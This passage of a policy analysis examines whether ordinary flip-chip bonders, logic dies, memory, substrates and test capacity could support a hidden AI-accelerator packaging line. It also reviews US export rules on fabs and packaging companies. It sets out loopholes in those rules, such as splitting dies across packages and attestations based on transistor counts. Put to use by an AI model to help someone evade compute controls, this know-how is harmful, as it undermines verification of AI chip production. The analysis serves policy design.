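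These records would usually be enough to trace a particular machine if investigators already suspected someone and could demand documents. They are much less useful for finding an unknown owner, because different companies and agencies hold them and nobody has to combine them.

### Export controls on ordinary bonders

American rules barely restrict ordinary flip-chip bonders themselves. The August 2026 eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, has three main entries for advanced chipmaking equipment: 3B001, 3B993 and 3B994. They cover lithography, deposition, etching and other wafer processing, and none lists bonders.

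A fourth entry, 3B991, covers less sensitive equipment and includes some die bonders. A computer-controlled bonder falls under it if it meets all three of these conditions:

- its maker specially designed it for hybrid integrated circuits, which combine several components in one unit;
- its stage travels more than 37.5 mm in each direction;
- it places dies to within less than 10 µm.

Many flip-chip bonders would meet the accuracy condition, but a machine designed for single-die processors may not meet the first condition. The entry also covers equipment that makes many bonds in one operation. A thermocompression bonder arguably does so, but a mass-reflow bonder makes no bonds itself. Some ordinary bonders may therefore fall outside the entry.

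The classification makes little difference to most sales. Items under 3B991 are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, which means a licence is required for a few countries, and China is not one of them. Chip testers are in a neighbouring entry with the same control.

Whether a sale needs an export licence can depend more on the buyer than on the type of machine. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* describes the case of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. From 2016 to September 2020, the American company Applied Materials lawfully sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of equipment that either fell under 3B991 or was not on the control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, then told Applied Materials that it needed a licence to supply SMIC. Applied Materials continued to supply SMIC by completing machines in South Korea, and in February 2026 it agreed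 to pay a penalty of about $252 million. These were wafer-processing machines, but the same kind of rule could apply to a bonder.

It can also apply to a transfer within China. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) describes a $1.5 million penalty against the German engineering company Exyte, whose Shanghai branch had helped transfer more than 800 items, including flowmeters and pressure transmitters, to an SMIC subsidiary. Exyte had disclosed the transfers itself, so the case does not show that BIS can detect such sales on its own.

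American export rules apply to American-made goods anywhere in the world, but to foreign goods only in certain cases, such as when they contain enough controlled American parts. A European or Asian bonder sold between two Asian companies may well fall outside the rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a major new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in November 2026. Its summary deals with advanced chips, data centres and the companies that make or package chips. *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access* (2026), an overview by the law firm Steptoe, lists five main changes, none of which concerns assembly machines. Ordinary bonders therefore appear to remain lightly controlled in the United States in late 2026.

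The position is less certain in the other main countries, which are the Netherlands, Japan, Singapore and China. Ordinary bonders are probably free of item-specific controls in all four, but the control lists change often and only their current texts could confirm this. The Netherlands and Japan both introduced national controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023, aimed at advanced wafer fabrication. Fortune (2023) reported that Japanese makers were still selling large amounts of less advanced machinery to China. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from 24% to 43% in a year. Singapore's list largely follows international control lists, which also concentrate on wafer processing. China's best-known controls cover materials such as gallium and rare earths. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reported in October 2026 that China would require exporters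 to register 40 more products in fields including AI, but its brief summary does not mention packaging machines.

Dutch rules would not cover all of Besi's machines, because the company makes many of them in Asia. A used machine also has to meet the rules of the country it leaves, and that country may have no connection with the machine's maker.

Congress may tighten the rules further. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the proposed MATCH Act would ban sales of certain lithography machines to all of China and restrict equipment, spare parts and servicing for five named Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei. A bonder at one of those companies might lose its maker's support, but one at an unrelated OSAT probably would not. The bill was still pending in early December, and the Netherlands, Germany, France and three other EU countries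 opposed it, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026).

### Sellers that held machines back

Some sellers have been more cautious than the rules seem to require. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had stopped selling used chipmaking equipment. According to Mobile World Live's account, three traders said the companies had been storing old machines in warehouses since 2022. One source said the companies feared that sales to China would cause trouble with the US government. Another said some Chinese buyers had been reselling equipment to Russia.

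Neither company confirmed the details. Samsung said only that it follows American export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment, according to Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*. The reports concern chipmaking tools in general and do not mention bonders. Still, they make it plausible that large companies would keep packaging machines off the market if selling them became politically risky. That would reduce supply, but one less cautious owner could still provide the few machines a hidden line needs.

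### How far old machines depend on their makers

Used bonders need spare parts and service, so control over these could in principle limit the used market. The Bridge Tronic machine, for example, lacks 28 parts. Of these, 23 are belts, motors, valves, cables and other small components of kinds that general industrial suppliers sell, though some may need an exact size or fitting. The other five are the bond head, a circuit board and three larger assemblies, which probably have to come from the maker or from another machine of the same family.

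An old bonder is also of little use without a working copy of its control program, which usually runs on an equally old computer. Moov's 2013 machine comes with its original computer, and the 2005 machine came with a spare hard disk and manuals. The buyer of a machine without these might have to ask the maker for help. The maker would then learn who owned the machine and could refuse.

Some tooling also has to match the die. The 2005 machine came with pick-up tools and flux plates, and the 2014 Esec listing includes needles and other parts for lifting dies off the film. A buyer with a different die would have to order new tooling, but a competent machine shop could probably make most of these small precision parts from drawings or samples.

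Experience may be the hardest thing to replace. A technician who knows the model can recognise a worn bearing or a badly calibrated camera from the pattern of placement errors, while a newcomer may spend weeks looking for the cause. But the model families in these listings have been in use for many years, so many people who do not work for the manufacturers have maintained them.

Lithography machines depend much more on their makers than bonders do. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes continued Dutch and Japanese servicing of advanced tools in Chinese fabs as a major gap in export controls. Withdrawing support for bonders would have a weaker effect, because they are simpler and a hidden line would use them for few hours. The 2013 machine would need 400 hours, less than 5% of a year, to place a million dies, so its owner could wait months for a part and still finish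 within the year. A commercial OSAT could not accept that delay, because its customers are waiting for deliveries.

Owners of old machines therefore still depend partly on the makers. The makers would learn of some owners through requests for bond heads, software or repairs, especially in the first months after a purchase. But an owner with a complete machine, some spares and an experienced technician might not need to contact the maker for years.

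### New machines

A record that covered only existing machines would soon be out of date. The earlier estimates imply that makers add new flip-chip bonders equal to 5 to 12.5% of the fleet each year. Within a year, the record would miss hundreds of machines, far more than a hidden line would need.

New machines should be easier to record than old ones, because there are few large makers and each knows its direct customers. Besi dominates the market for the most accurate machines. But a lower-grade package does not need that accuracy, so a new maker would only have to match twenty-year-old bonders.

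Several companies besides the biggest suppliers make flip-chip bonders, including Hanmi in South Korea, Shibaura and Panasonic in Japan, and Capcon in China. Some machines that place parts on circuit boards can also place flip chips. An agreement that recorded only Besi, ASMPT and Kulicke & Soffa machines would therefore leave untracked alternatives on the market.

Yole Group puts Chinese makers' share of their home market at less than 14%. That figure covers many types of packaging machine and reflects a market where Chinese buyers could usually choose foreign equipment, so it does not show how many bonders Chinese makers could supply if foreign ones became unavailable.

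Buyers look for alternatives when supply seems at risk. Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* reports that the two companies have been testing etching machines from the Chinese maker AMEC for possible use in their Chinese factories. The tests began about two years earlier, and the evaluation was still under way. Etching is much more demanding than placing dies on coarse bumps, and a large memory producer cannot risk a drop in yield. The operator of a small packaging line could accept a slower or less reliable machine.

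## What a hidden packaging line would still need

A bonder is useless without dies to place, substrates to put them on, memory, a way to test the result and people who know the process. Most of these leave clearer records than a used machine does, and some come from very few suppliers.

The amounts depend on the design. The table compares the amounts needed for a million accelerators similar to Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 and for a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has two processor dies and HBM. It leaves out losses, so real orders would be larger.

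| Input | GDDR design | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1 million of about 750 mm² | 2 million of about 665 mm² |
| Memory | 32 million chips of 3 GB | 8 million HBM stacks |
| Interposers | none | at least 1 million |
| Organic substrates | 1 million | 1 million |

### Logic dies

TSMC dominates advanced logic, though Samsung and Intel also run leading-edge fabs. SMIC is the main Chinese producer of 7 nm-class chips. Older processes, such as the 14 nm class, have more suppliers.

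The number of wafers an operator needs depends heavily on die size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random with a density D, the share of working dies of area A is

Y = e^(−A × D)

The research institute Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor that measures 137 mm². If 70% of those dies work, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. The next table applies that density to three designs, using the standard estimate of how many dies fit on a 300 mm wafer.

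| Processor in each accelerator | Dies per wafer | Working share | Wafers for a million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 750 mm² die | 70 | 14% | 101,000 |
| Two 400 mm² dies | 143 | 35% | 40,000 |
| One 137 mm² die | 459 | 70% | 3,100 |

Two medium dies need far fewer wafers than one large die of nearly the same total area. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in its successor, the Ascend 950. An unmodified phone line could package the smallest die, but five or six of these dies would be needed to match the silicon in one large die.

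The 70% is an assumption. The true wafer counts for large dies are probably lower, because designers can rescue many faulty dies by switching off the broken cores. Either way, the counts are small next to China's capacity. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) conservatively put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer processes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. A million 750 mm² dies would take about 14% of a year's output.

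An order for dies leaves a detailed record, because the fab receives the complete layout, has masks made for it, and logs every batch of wafers. American rules have added to this record since January 2025. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a fab that exports chips made on 16/14 nm or finer processes must vet the companies that design them, and needs a trustworthy statement of each chip's performance to avoid a licence requirement.

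### Memory

The newest generation of GDDR comes from the same three companies that dominate HBM: Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. But while a few accelerator companies buy nearly all HBM, GDDR goes to many makers of graphics cards, often through distributors. An RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB, so a million accelerators with 96 GB each would use as much graphics memory as three million of these cards. A memory maker would notice an order of that size, especially during the shortage of 2026. An order for the 1.6 million chips needed for 50,000 accelerators, however, would look like one from an ordinary card maker.

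LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, has more suppliers, including the Chinese company CXMT. A million accelerators with 96 GB each would need as much memory as eight million phones with 12 GB each, which is less than 1% of the world's yearly phone sales.

Huawei seems to have chosen something like this for one version of its current chip, the Ascend 950PR, which has 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 TB/s. Epoch AI infers that the memory is LPDDR or something close to it, because the bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, of which 750,000 will be 950PRs. On paper, each 950PR has about half the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia H100. Together they would supply roughly 380,000 (43%) of the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Huawei that year.

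The 950PR is therefore good evidence that a company can make accelerators at scale without HBM. It is weaker evidence that ordinary packaging lines could assemble such chips, because it contains several logic dies and may need an interposer or silicon bridges to connect them.

HBM is much harder to obtain. Patel and colleagues estimated that CXMT would make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips. Until then, Chinese companies had relied largely on imports. According to Patel and colleagues, these companies acquired 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Seven million arrived in the month between 2 December 2024, when the United States announced restrictions, and the deadline for full compliance.

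Large movements of HBM can show up in company accounts. Epoch AI estimates smuggling from the monthly revenue filings of two Samsung distributors, treating sales above their normal level as HBM and assuming a price of $15 per GB. It calls the result highly speculative, and the distributors' sales could have risen for other reasons. The method also works only for flows large enough to stand out from ordinary business, and a modest purchase of GDDR or LPDDR would not stand out.

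### Substrates and build-up film

Unlike a bonder, which can serve many products, a substrate fits only the die it was designed for. The main producers of large organic substrates include Ibiden and Shinko in Japan, Unimicron and Nan Ya PCB in Taiwan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea and AT&S in Austria. Chinese companies such as Shennan Circuits are trying to catch up. Nearly all these producers depend on one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, for the build-up film that insulates the copper layers from one another.

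A million accelerators would use little of this film. At 67.5 mm on a side, the largest size Amkor lists, a million substrates cover about 4,600 m². If each has eight layers of film on each side, they need about 73,000 m² of film, not counting offcuts. PC makers ship around 250 million machines a year, nearly all with a processor on a smaller substrate of this type. Because Ajinomoto has a near-monopoly on the film, it would be easy to cut off a known buyer, but film sales alone would probably not reveal an unknown one.

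The substrate order is more revealing, and few other purchases give an outside company as much information about the finished product. The customer has to provide a drawing that shows the position of every bump and solder ball. An engineer at the substrate company could tell from the number of power connections and memory channels that the part is a large processor, though perhaps not whether it is for AI or graphics.

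### Test equipment and programs

Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most of the machines that test advanced chips. Testing a million single-die accelerators a year would probably take only a few dozen test positions, so the machines would be a small purchase.

The test program can be harder to get than the tester. A tester feeds the chip long sequences of signals and compares its responses with the correct ones. The chip's designer generates both the signals and the correct responses from the circuit, so an operator who designed the chip already has them. An operator packaging another company's dies would not, and might have to test each package on its board instead.

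That shortcut does not find bad dies before packaging. If only 14% of the dies on a wafer work and nobody tests them first, the line will package about six bad dies for every good one and waste a substrate on each bad die. Wafer testing is therefore close to essential for large dies from an immature process. It requires a probe card, a set of fine contacts custom-built for the die. *先进封装量价齐升，测试设备景气上行* (刘 and 陈, 2026), from Dongguan Securities, describes wafer testing as technically harder than final testing, with fewer competitors. It also reports that Chinese-made testers are coming into use and that independent test companies are growing. An operator could hire one of those companies, but the company's staff would see the chips.

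### Process engineers

A line making a million lower-grade packages a year would have a few dozen machines and test positions. It might need about ten experienced engineers and several dozen operators, but that is only a guess based on the equipment.

Such people are easiest to find where the packaging industry is large. Epoch AI considers packaging a Chinese strength, developed through decades of outsourced work at JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Asia Times calls the sector relatively immune to American technology restrictions. Experienced staff also move between companies. 华金证券's *盛合晶微（688820.SH）新股覆盖研究* (2026) profiles SJ Semiconductor, which was founded by SMIC and JCET in 2014 and now has the largest capacity in mainland China for bumping 300 mm wafers. One of the company's vice-presidents had been a research manager at TSMC for more than ten years, and another had worked at Amkor.

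Whole plants can also be sold. Wilcox (2026), in *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, reports that AMD sold Tongfu an 85% stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, for about $371 million in 2016. Tongfu's joint ventures received a permanent, royalty-free licence to AMD's packaging technology, which they may use for any customer at those two sites. AMD still relies on the joint ventures and bought $1.5 billion of services from them in the first nine months of 2025. Tongfu also named Huawei's chip design company as an important customer, but Wilcox found no public record of whether Tongfu has used AMD's technology for anyone other than AMD.

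Hiring leaves a weak trace. Tax and employment records list a declared company's staff, and a former employer may notice when several engineers leave together, but neither shows what the engineers are now packaging.

### If inspectors count the dies

The main objection to worrying about bonders, which follows from Koopmanschap and Barten's proposal, is that spare machines are harmless if inspectors account for every die. They could record the dies that leave each fab, match them against finished packages and scrap, and investigate any shortfall.

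This is a strong argument for dies made after such a system begins, but the record would have to be very accurate. A 1% error in a million dies is 10,000 dies, in theory more than enough for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The record would also have to include rejected dies until someone destroys them, because a die that fails one customer's test may still work with some cores switched off.

A count of dies that starts today also misses those that companies have already stored. Bare dies keep for years in dry storage, and a single bonder could work through a large stock of them quickly. An agreement would need an inventory of existing dies, and the inventory's accuracy would depend partly on what the owners chose to declare.

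### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

The best-known diversion of AI dies happened even though the fab kept normal business records. US restrictions cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced processes in 2020. Sophgo, a Chinese chip company, later ordered a chip from TSMC that closely resembled Huawei's Ascend 910. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, the next version of that processor, and found that TSMC had made the die. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei*, citing Reuters, reported that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei.

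Estimates of the number of dies differ by almost half. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and Huawei had all of them. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* also gives over two million, while Patel and colleagues put the number at more than 2.9 million. Each 910C needs two dies, and industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of the packages survive assembly.

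| Dies diverted | Possible 910Cs | Working 910Cs at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 million | 750,000 |
| 2.9 million | 1.45 million | 1.09 million |

The value of the order is consistent with both estimates. Epoch AI puts it at roughly $500 million, which would buy 50,000 wafers at an assumed $10,000 each. With room for about 80 dies of 665 mm² per wafer, that makes about four million dies. The lower estimate would then mean that half of the dies were usable, and the higher one that nearly three-quarters were. Either yield is plausible for a process that TSMC had been running for years.

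TSMC's penalty is also unclear. Notebookcheck writes that TSMC was fined $1 billion, but the Institute for Progress described a fine of that size as still under assessment. After a later teardown found a TSMC die in a 910C, Notebookcheck quoted TSMC as saying that this was the same die as in October 2024 and that it had since stopped making and selling it.

TSMC must have known how many dies it shipped and to which company, so a simple count would not have caught the diversion. TSMC was mistaken about what the chip was and who would end up with it. Fabs then relied largely on what their customers told them about a chip, according to CSIS, and the January 2025 rule was meant to correct this. A teardown of a finished product exposed the order, but only after Huawei had the dies.

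However, the case is a poor precedent for an ordinary flip-chip line. Huawei had designed these dies for HBM, and their memory connections cannot be changed after manufacture. Turning them into accelerators required interposers and millions of HBM stacks. A hidden ordinary line would need dies designed for GDDR or LPDDR. Companies such as Nvidia normally sell these already packaged, and a smuggler who can get finished RTX 5090s does not need to package dies. Hidden packaging of this kind would mainly help someone with a direct supply of suitable dies, from a cooperative fab or an old stockpile.

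China has such a supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* explains that American controls force Chinese companies to make their advanced AI chips in fabs inside China. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, says Huawei makes its dies on SMIC's 7 nm technology and planned to roughly double production of its main AI chip in 2026. Huawei is also building its own fabs, according to Patel and colleagues. Inspectors would have to enter all these fabs to count the dies. A government that refused them entry would probably also keep them out of its packaging plants, so a list of bonders would not help much. The list would be more useful against stockpiles, because a company that opened its fabs to inspectors might still have undeclared dies from earlier years.

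### The scarcest input for Chinese accelerators

Analysts disagree about what limits Chinese AI chip production. Wilcox quotes a Chinese securities report from March 2026: "advanced packaging and testing will determine the upper limit of computing power supply". Patel and colleagues name HBM as the limit, as does Epoch AI. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026 as China accelerates domestic hardware* ranks SMIC's wafer capacity and yield first and HBM second among the limits on Cambricon, a smaller rival of Huawei.

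The evidence is strongest for HBM, at least in Huawei's case. Patel and colleagues calculated that Chinese fabs could supply the dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if HBM were plentiful, but that Chinese HBM would be enough for at most 300,000. They also point out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

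Their forecast for total output looks less accurate. In September 2025 they expected that Huawei could not build even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million breaks down by memory supply as follows.

| Memory source | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory (950PR) | 750,000 |
| Old stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
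| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The figure for Chinese HBM is close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. Total output is much higher, mainly because Huawei designed a chip that avoids the HBM shortage. Patel and colleagues had dismissed GDDR and LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. Huawei's choice and heavy Chinese demand for GDDR cards suggest buyers now accept these memories for at least part of the work.

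The claim about packaging may well be true of packaging that uses interposers. Demand is high. In January 2026 刘 and 陈 reported that Chinese packaging companies were running at full capacity and that several had raised prices. They attribute this to AI, whose leading chips need interposers and HBM. The securities report that Wilcox quotes also refers to advanced packaging, so the shortage it describes is probably in interposer capacity. Tom's Hardware writes that Chinese OSATs offer nothing like CoWoS, which is hard to reconcile with a 75% survival rate for the 910C. Neither the securities report nor Tom's Hardware shows a shortage of ordinary flip-chip bonders.

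TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) treats SMIC's wafer capacity and advanced packaging as the two ways China might make up for its older processes. That is a different question from what limits production today, and the limit is likely to change. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, but only 11 times as much in 2028. It expects the weakness of Huawei's processors to matter more by then, and if Huawei pairs more logic with each gigabyte of memory, SMIC's wafers could become the limit.

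A lower-grade accelerator avoids both the HBM shortage and any shortage of interposers. It still needs logic dies, which compete with phone processors and better accelerators for SMIC's wafers.

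## Existing rules that watch packaging companies

The United States barely restricts ordinary flip-chip bonders, but since January 2025 it has restricted what packaging companies may do with advanced dies. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), fabs and OSATs must treat nearly every advanced logic die as an AI chip until a trusted company vouches for it. The rule applies to dies and finished packages, so in principle it could cover a lower-grade AI package regardless of which machine assembled it.

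### Which dies the rule presumes to be AI chips

US export law defines an AI chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A chip falls under the main control entry, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of logic die. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. The RTX Pro 6000 performs about 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 8,000 (2,000 × 4).

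A fab cannot easily check these numbers. BIS explains that contracts may forbid a fab from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. Fabs therefore relied on what customers told them, which is how TSMC came to make dies for Huawei.

The rule shifts the burden of proof to fabs and OSATs, which must presume that certain logic dies are data-centre chips under 3A090.a when they export them or transfer them within a foreign country. The presumption covers every logic die made on a 16/14 nm or finer process, or with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat. There is no minimum size, so phone processors and network chips are also covered. The presumption applies only to fabs and OSATs, so a trader who resells dies does not have to make it, although the performance limits still apply.

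### Three ways to rebut the presumption

A fab or OSAT can overcome the presumption in any of these ways:

1. An approved or authorised chip designer provides a data sheet or statement showing that the chip's performance is below the limits.
2. The fab packages the die itself, outside China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has few enough transistors.
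3. An OSAT on the government's approved list packages the die and makes the same attestation.

BIS named 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. An authorised designer must come from Taiwan or one of certain US partner countries, have no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country, and agree to let the fab report on it to BIS.

The limits for the attestation depend on the date of export and on whether the package contains HBM.

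| Date of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | under 30 billion | under 30 billion |
| 2027 | under 30 billion | under 35 billion |
| 2028 | under 30 billion | no higher limit stated |
| 2029 onwards | under 30 billion | under 40 billion |

The missing limit for 2028 looks like a drafting error. Under a literal reading, the limit for that year falls back to 30 billion. Another paragraph applies the presumption to packages below the limits, although BIS explains that it means packages above them.

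The company estimates the number of transistors on a die by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. It then adds up the counts for all the advanced logic dies in the package. Four dies of 100 mm² each, on a process with 100 million transistors per square millimetre, count as 40 billion transistors. Real chips are less densely packed, so a company close to the limit may instead use design software to count the transistors in the layout.

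BIS chose this measure because a fab knows its own process, and the fab and OSAT can work out the count together. BIS considers a package under the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip. That is reasonable for chips made on the newest processes, but less so for large dies on older ones. Groq's 14 nm chip has 26.8 billion transistors, according to the company, and performs up to 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 6,000, well above 4,800. An OSAT could truthfully attest that this chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, and would then no longer have to presume that it is an AI chip, even though it would still legally be one.

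### The approved list and the reports to government

The January 2025 rule lists 24 companies. Some are large OSATs, such as Amkor, ASE and Powertech, and others are chipmakers with their own packaging plants, such as Intel, Samsung and TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started from companies that already handled advanced logic chips, left out those from Macau and the embargoed countries, and vetted the rest using public and government information. The list appears unchanged in a June 2025 online copy of BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740*, though BIS may have revised it since.

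A company that wants to join sends BIS a request with the addresses of all its sites, its ownership, any links to governments or armed forces, and the advanced chips it expects to package. It must also keep records and let US officials inspect its sites. A committee from several government departments decides whether to admit the company, and BIS can later suspend or remove it. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot join. This rules out STATS ChipPAC, for example, which is based in Singapore but belongs to China's JCET.

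An OSAT that is not on the list may still package advanced dies. A fab can send it dies if their designer is approved or authorised and the designer's statement clears them, or if the fab obtains a licence.

Fabs file the regular reports, which cover only authorised designers. Every quarter, the fab gives BIS each designer's name and address, which chips it bought and how many. The fab also completes a form with 21 questions, such as whether the customer has no website, has ordered more than a company of its size would need, or is paying above the market price. An unresolved "yes" is a warning sign that the fab must investigate before it proceeds.

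The fab must tell BIS who designed the dies and how many it sold, but not which company packages them. Once a designer moves from authorised to approved, the fab no longer has to report that designer's purchases. Approved OSATs file no regular reports, and the rule does not require them to disclose how many bonders they own.

### Amendments and enforcement up to December 2026

A presumption that a die is an AI chip matters only if sending an AI chip to that destination requires a licence. The worldwide licence requirement came from a separate January 2025 measure, the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, and stopped enforcing it. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) confirms that the rule on fabs and OSATs remained in effect. But that rule probably had little practical effect on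 shipments between places such as Taiwan and South Korea for the year and a half after BIS's announcement.

The rule originally gave designers from partner countries until 13 April 2026 to apply for approval. Days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). After the new deadline, a designer counts as authorised only for the 180 days after it applies. BIS expected the extension to add 20 approved designers.

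In November 2026 BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and replaced it. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the new rule tightens controls on fabs and OSATs and is open for comment until 19 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), fabs and OSATs now need a licence anywhere in the world to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. The law firm expects immediate disruption for unapproved designers from countries such as Israel, who cannot become authorised. The expected disruption supports the view that the earlier presumption had not restricted these designers much.

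The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) adds that the new rule changes the presumptions for chips from designers in countries subject to a licence requirement. Fewer chips may therefore be cleared by transistor count than before.

Miller & Chevalier's review of enforcement describes no case involving a packaging company or a false transistor count. This is weak evidence of compliance, because enforcement cases take years. In June 2026, for example, BIS penalised the German company Bosch about $36 million under a rule that dates from 2020. The review also includes $140 million in penalties and forfeitures for Cadence, which makes chip design software. BIS received $44 million more for enforcement in the 2026 fiscal year and has asked for a further $215 million, which would more than double its enforcement team.

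### Small dies in a large package

BIS identified the main weakness of its earlier guidance, which warned fabs about designs with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors, then hire an OSAT to build it into a package that exceeds the performance limits. The fab would see only the die, and the OSAT might not know what the customer had told the fab.

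The 2025 rule addresses this gap by counting all the advanced logic dies in the finished package. But it is weak because it relies on the designer to be honest about what a die is for. If an authorised designer states that a die is below the performance limits, the fab can send it to any OSAT without anyone counting the dies in the final package. Until the end of 2026, a company could be an authorised designer without any US agency having vetted it.

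The following cases apply the January 2025 text to the kinds of chip that an ordinary flip-chip line could package.

The rule catches Nvidia's GB202, the large die in the RTX Pro 6000, even though it uses GDDR memory and no HBM. Nvidia says the GB202 has 92.2 billion transistors, which is three times the present limit and more than twice the limit for 2029, so neither a fab nor an OSAT could clear it on transistor count. Nvidia is an approved designer, but an accurate data sheet would show a TPP well above 4,800.

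A smaller version of the GB202 could pass the transistor-count test. At the GB202's density, 30 billion transistors fit on about 244 mm² and 40 billion on about 325 mm². If performance shrank in proportion to area, these dies would have TPPs of about 2,600 and 3,500. Both would still be AI chips under 3A090.a if sold for data centres, because they would have more than 5.92 TPP per square millimetre. From 2029, a chip with more than 40% of the arithmetic speed of an RTX Pro 6000 could therefore pass the test.

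If an unknown designer ordered dies with 15 billion transistors each and wanted four in a package, an approved OSAT would count 60 billion transistors and could not give the attestation. If the dies went to an unlisted OSAT, the fab would have to presume that even a single die was an AI chip. The rule handles this case well unless the designer is authorised and lies.

The rule is less useful when the four dies go into four separate packages. Each package would pass at 15 billion transistors, because the rule does not add up transistors across the packages on a circuit board or in a data centre. The operator would lose the fast links between dies in a shared package, but that matters little for work made up of many separate tasks.

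American export rules cover many foreign chips because fabs make them with American tools, software or technology. A die that involves none of these and never passes through the United States is outside US jurisdiction, so an OSAT could package it without being on any list.

Few advanced dies fit that description today. BIS calls it "extremely challenging" to exceed its performance limits without US technology, and SMIC still uses American machines. But the rule depends on companies being willing to attest, keep records and admit inspectors. A Chinese fab that sends Huawei's dies to a Chinese OSAT may be breaking US law, but BIS would not learn of it from a fab report or an inspection. For chips made and packaged in China, US jurisdiction is mostly a basis for punishing companies after a violation.

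### Tongfu and AMD's former plants

The Chinese OSAT Tongfu and its joint ventures with AMD cannot join the approved list, but AMD still uses them. AMD sold Tongfu its only packaging plants, in Suzhou and Penang, in 2016 and kept a 15% stake. Wilcox reports that China's state chip investment fund provided about three-quarters of the money for the purchase. The US committee that screens foreign investments did not review the sale, which was treated as a routine restructuring. At the time, packaging looked like mature factory work with little strategic value.

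AMD told American investors in October 2015 about the joint ventures' permanent licence to its packaging technology, but did not publish the agreement. According to a reply that Tongfu sent to China's securities regulator in December 2016, AMD cannot revoke the licence, even if it sells its remaining stake, and the joint ventures cannot transfer it.

Wilcox argues that export controls cannot restrict this technology because they regulate transfers, and this transfer took place years before the rule. That is true of the know-how, since the engineers have already learned the process, but Washington could still restrict Tongfu's access to American goods, for example.

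Wilcox is less convincing on the approved list. The rule lets an approved designer clear its own chips, and it contains no deadline to support his claim that all shipments of advanced computing chips through unlisted packagers have required a licence since April 2025. AMD is an approved designer, so its data sheet is enough to clear a PC processor below the performance limits, even if Tongfu packages it. This helps explain how AMD could buy 25% more from the joint ventures in the first nine months of 2025 than a year earlier. Wilcox believes no other supplier could take over these orders, which would make sanctions on Tongfu costly for AMD too.

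TSMC packages the MI300X, one of AMD's leading accelerators, according to Wilcox, and a data sheet could not clear a chip of that class. Since November 2026, sending AI chips to Malaysia, where the Penang plant is, has also required a licence, with some exceptions (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026).

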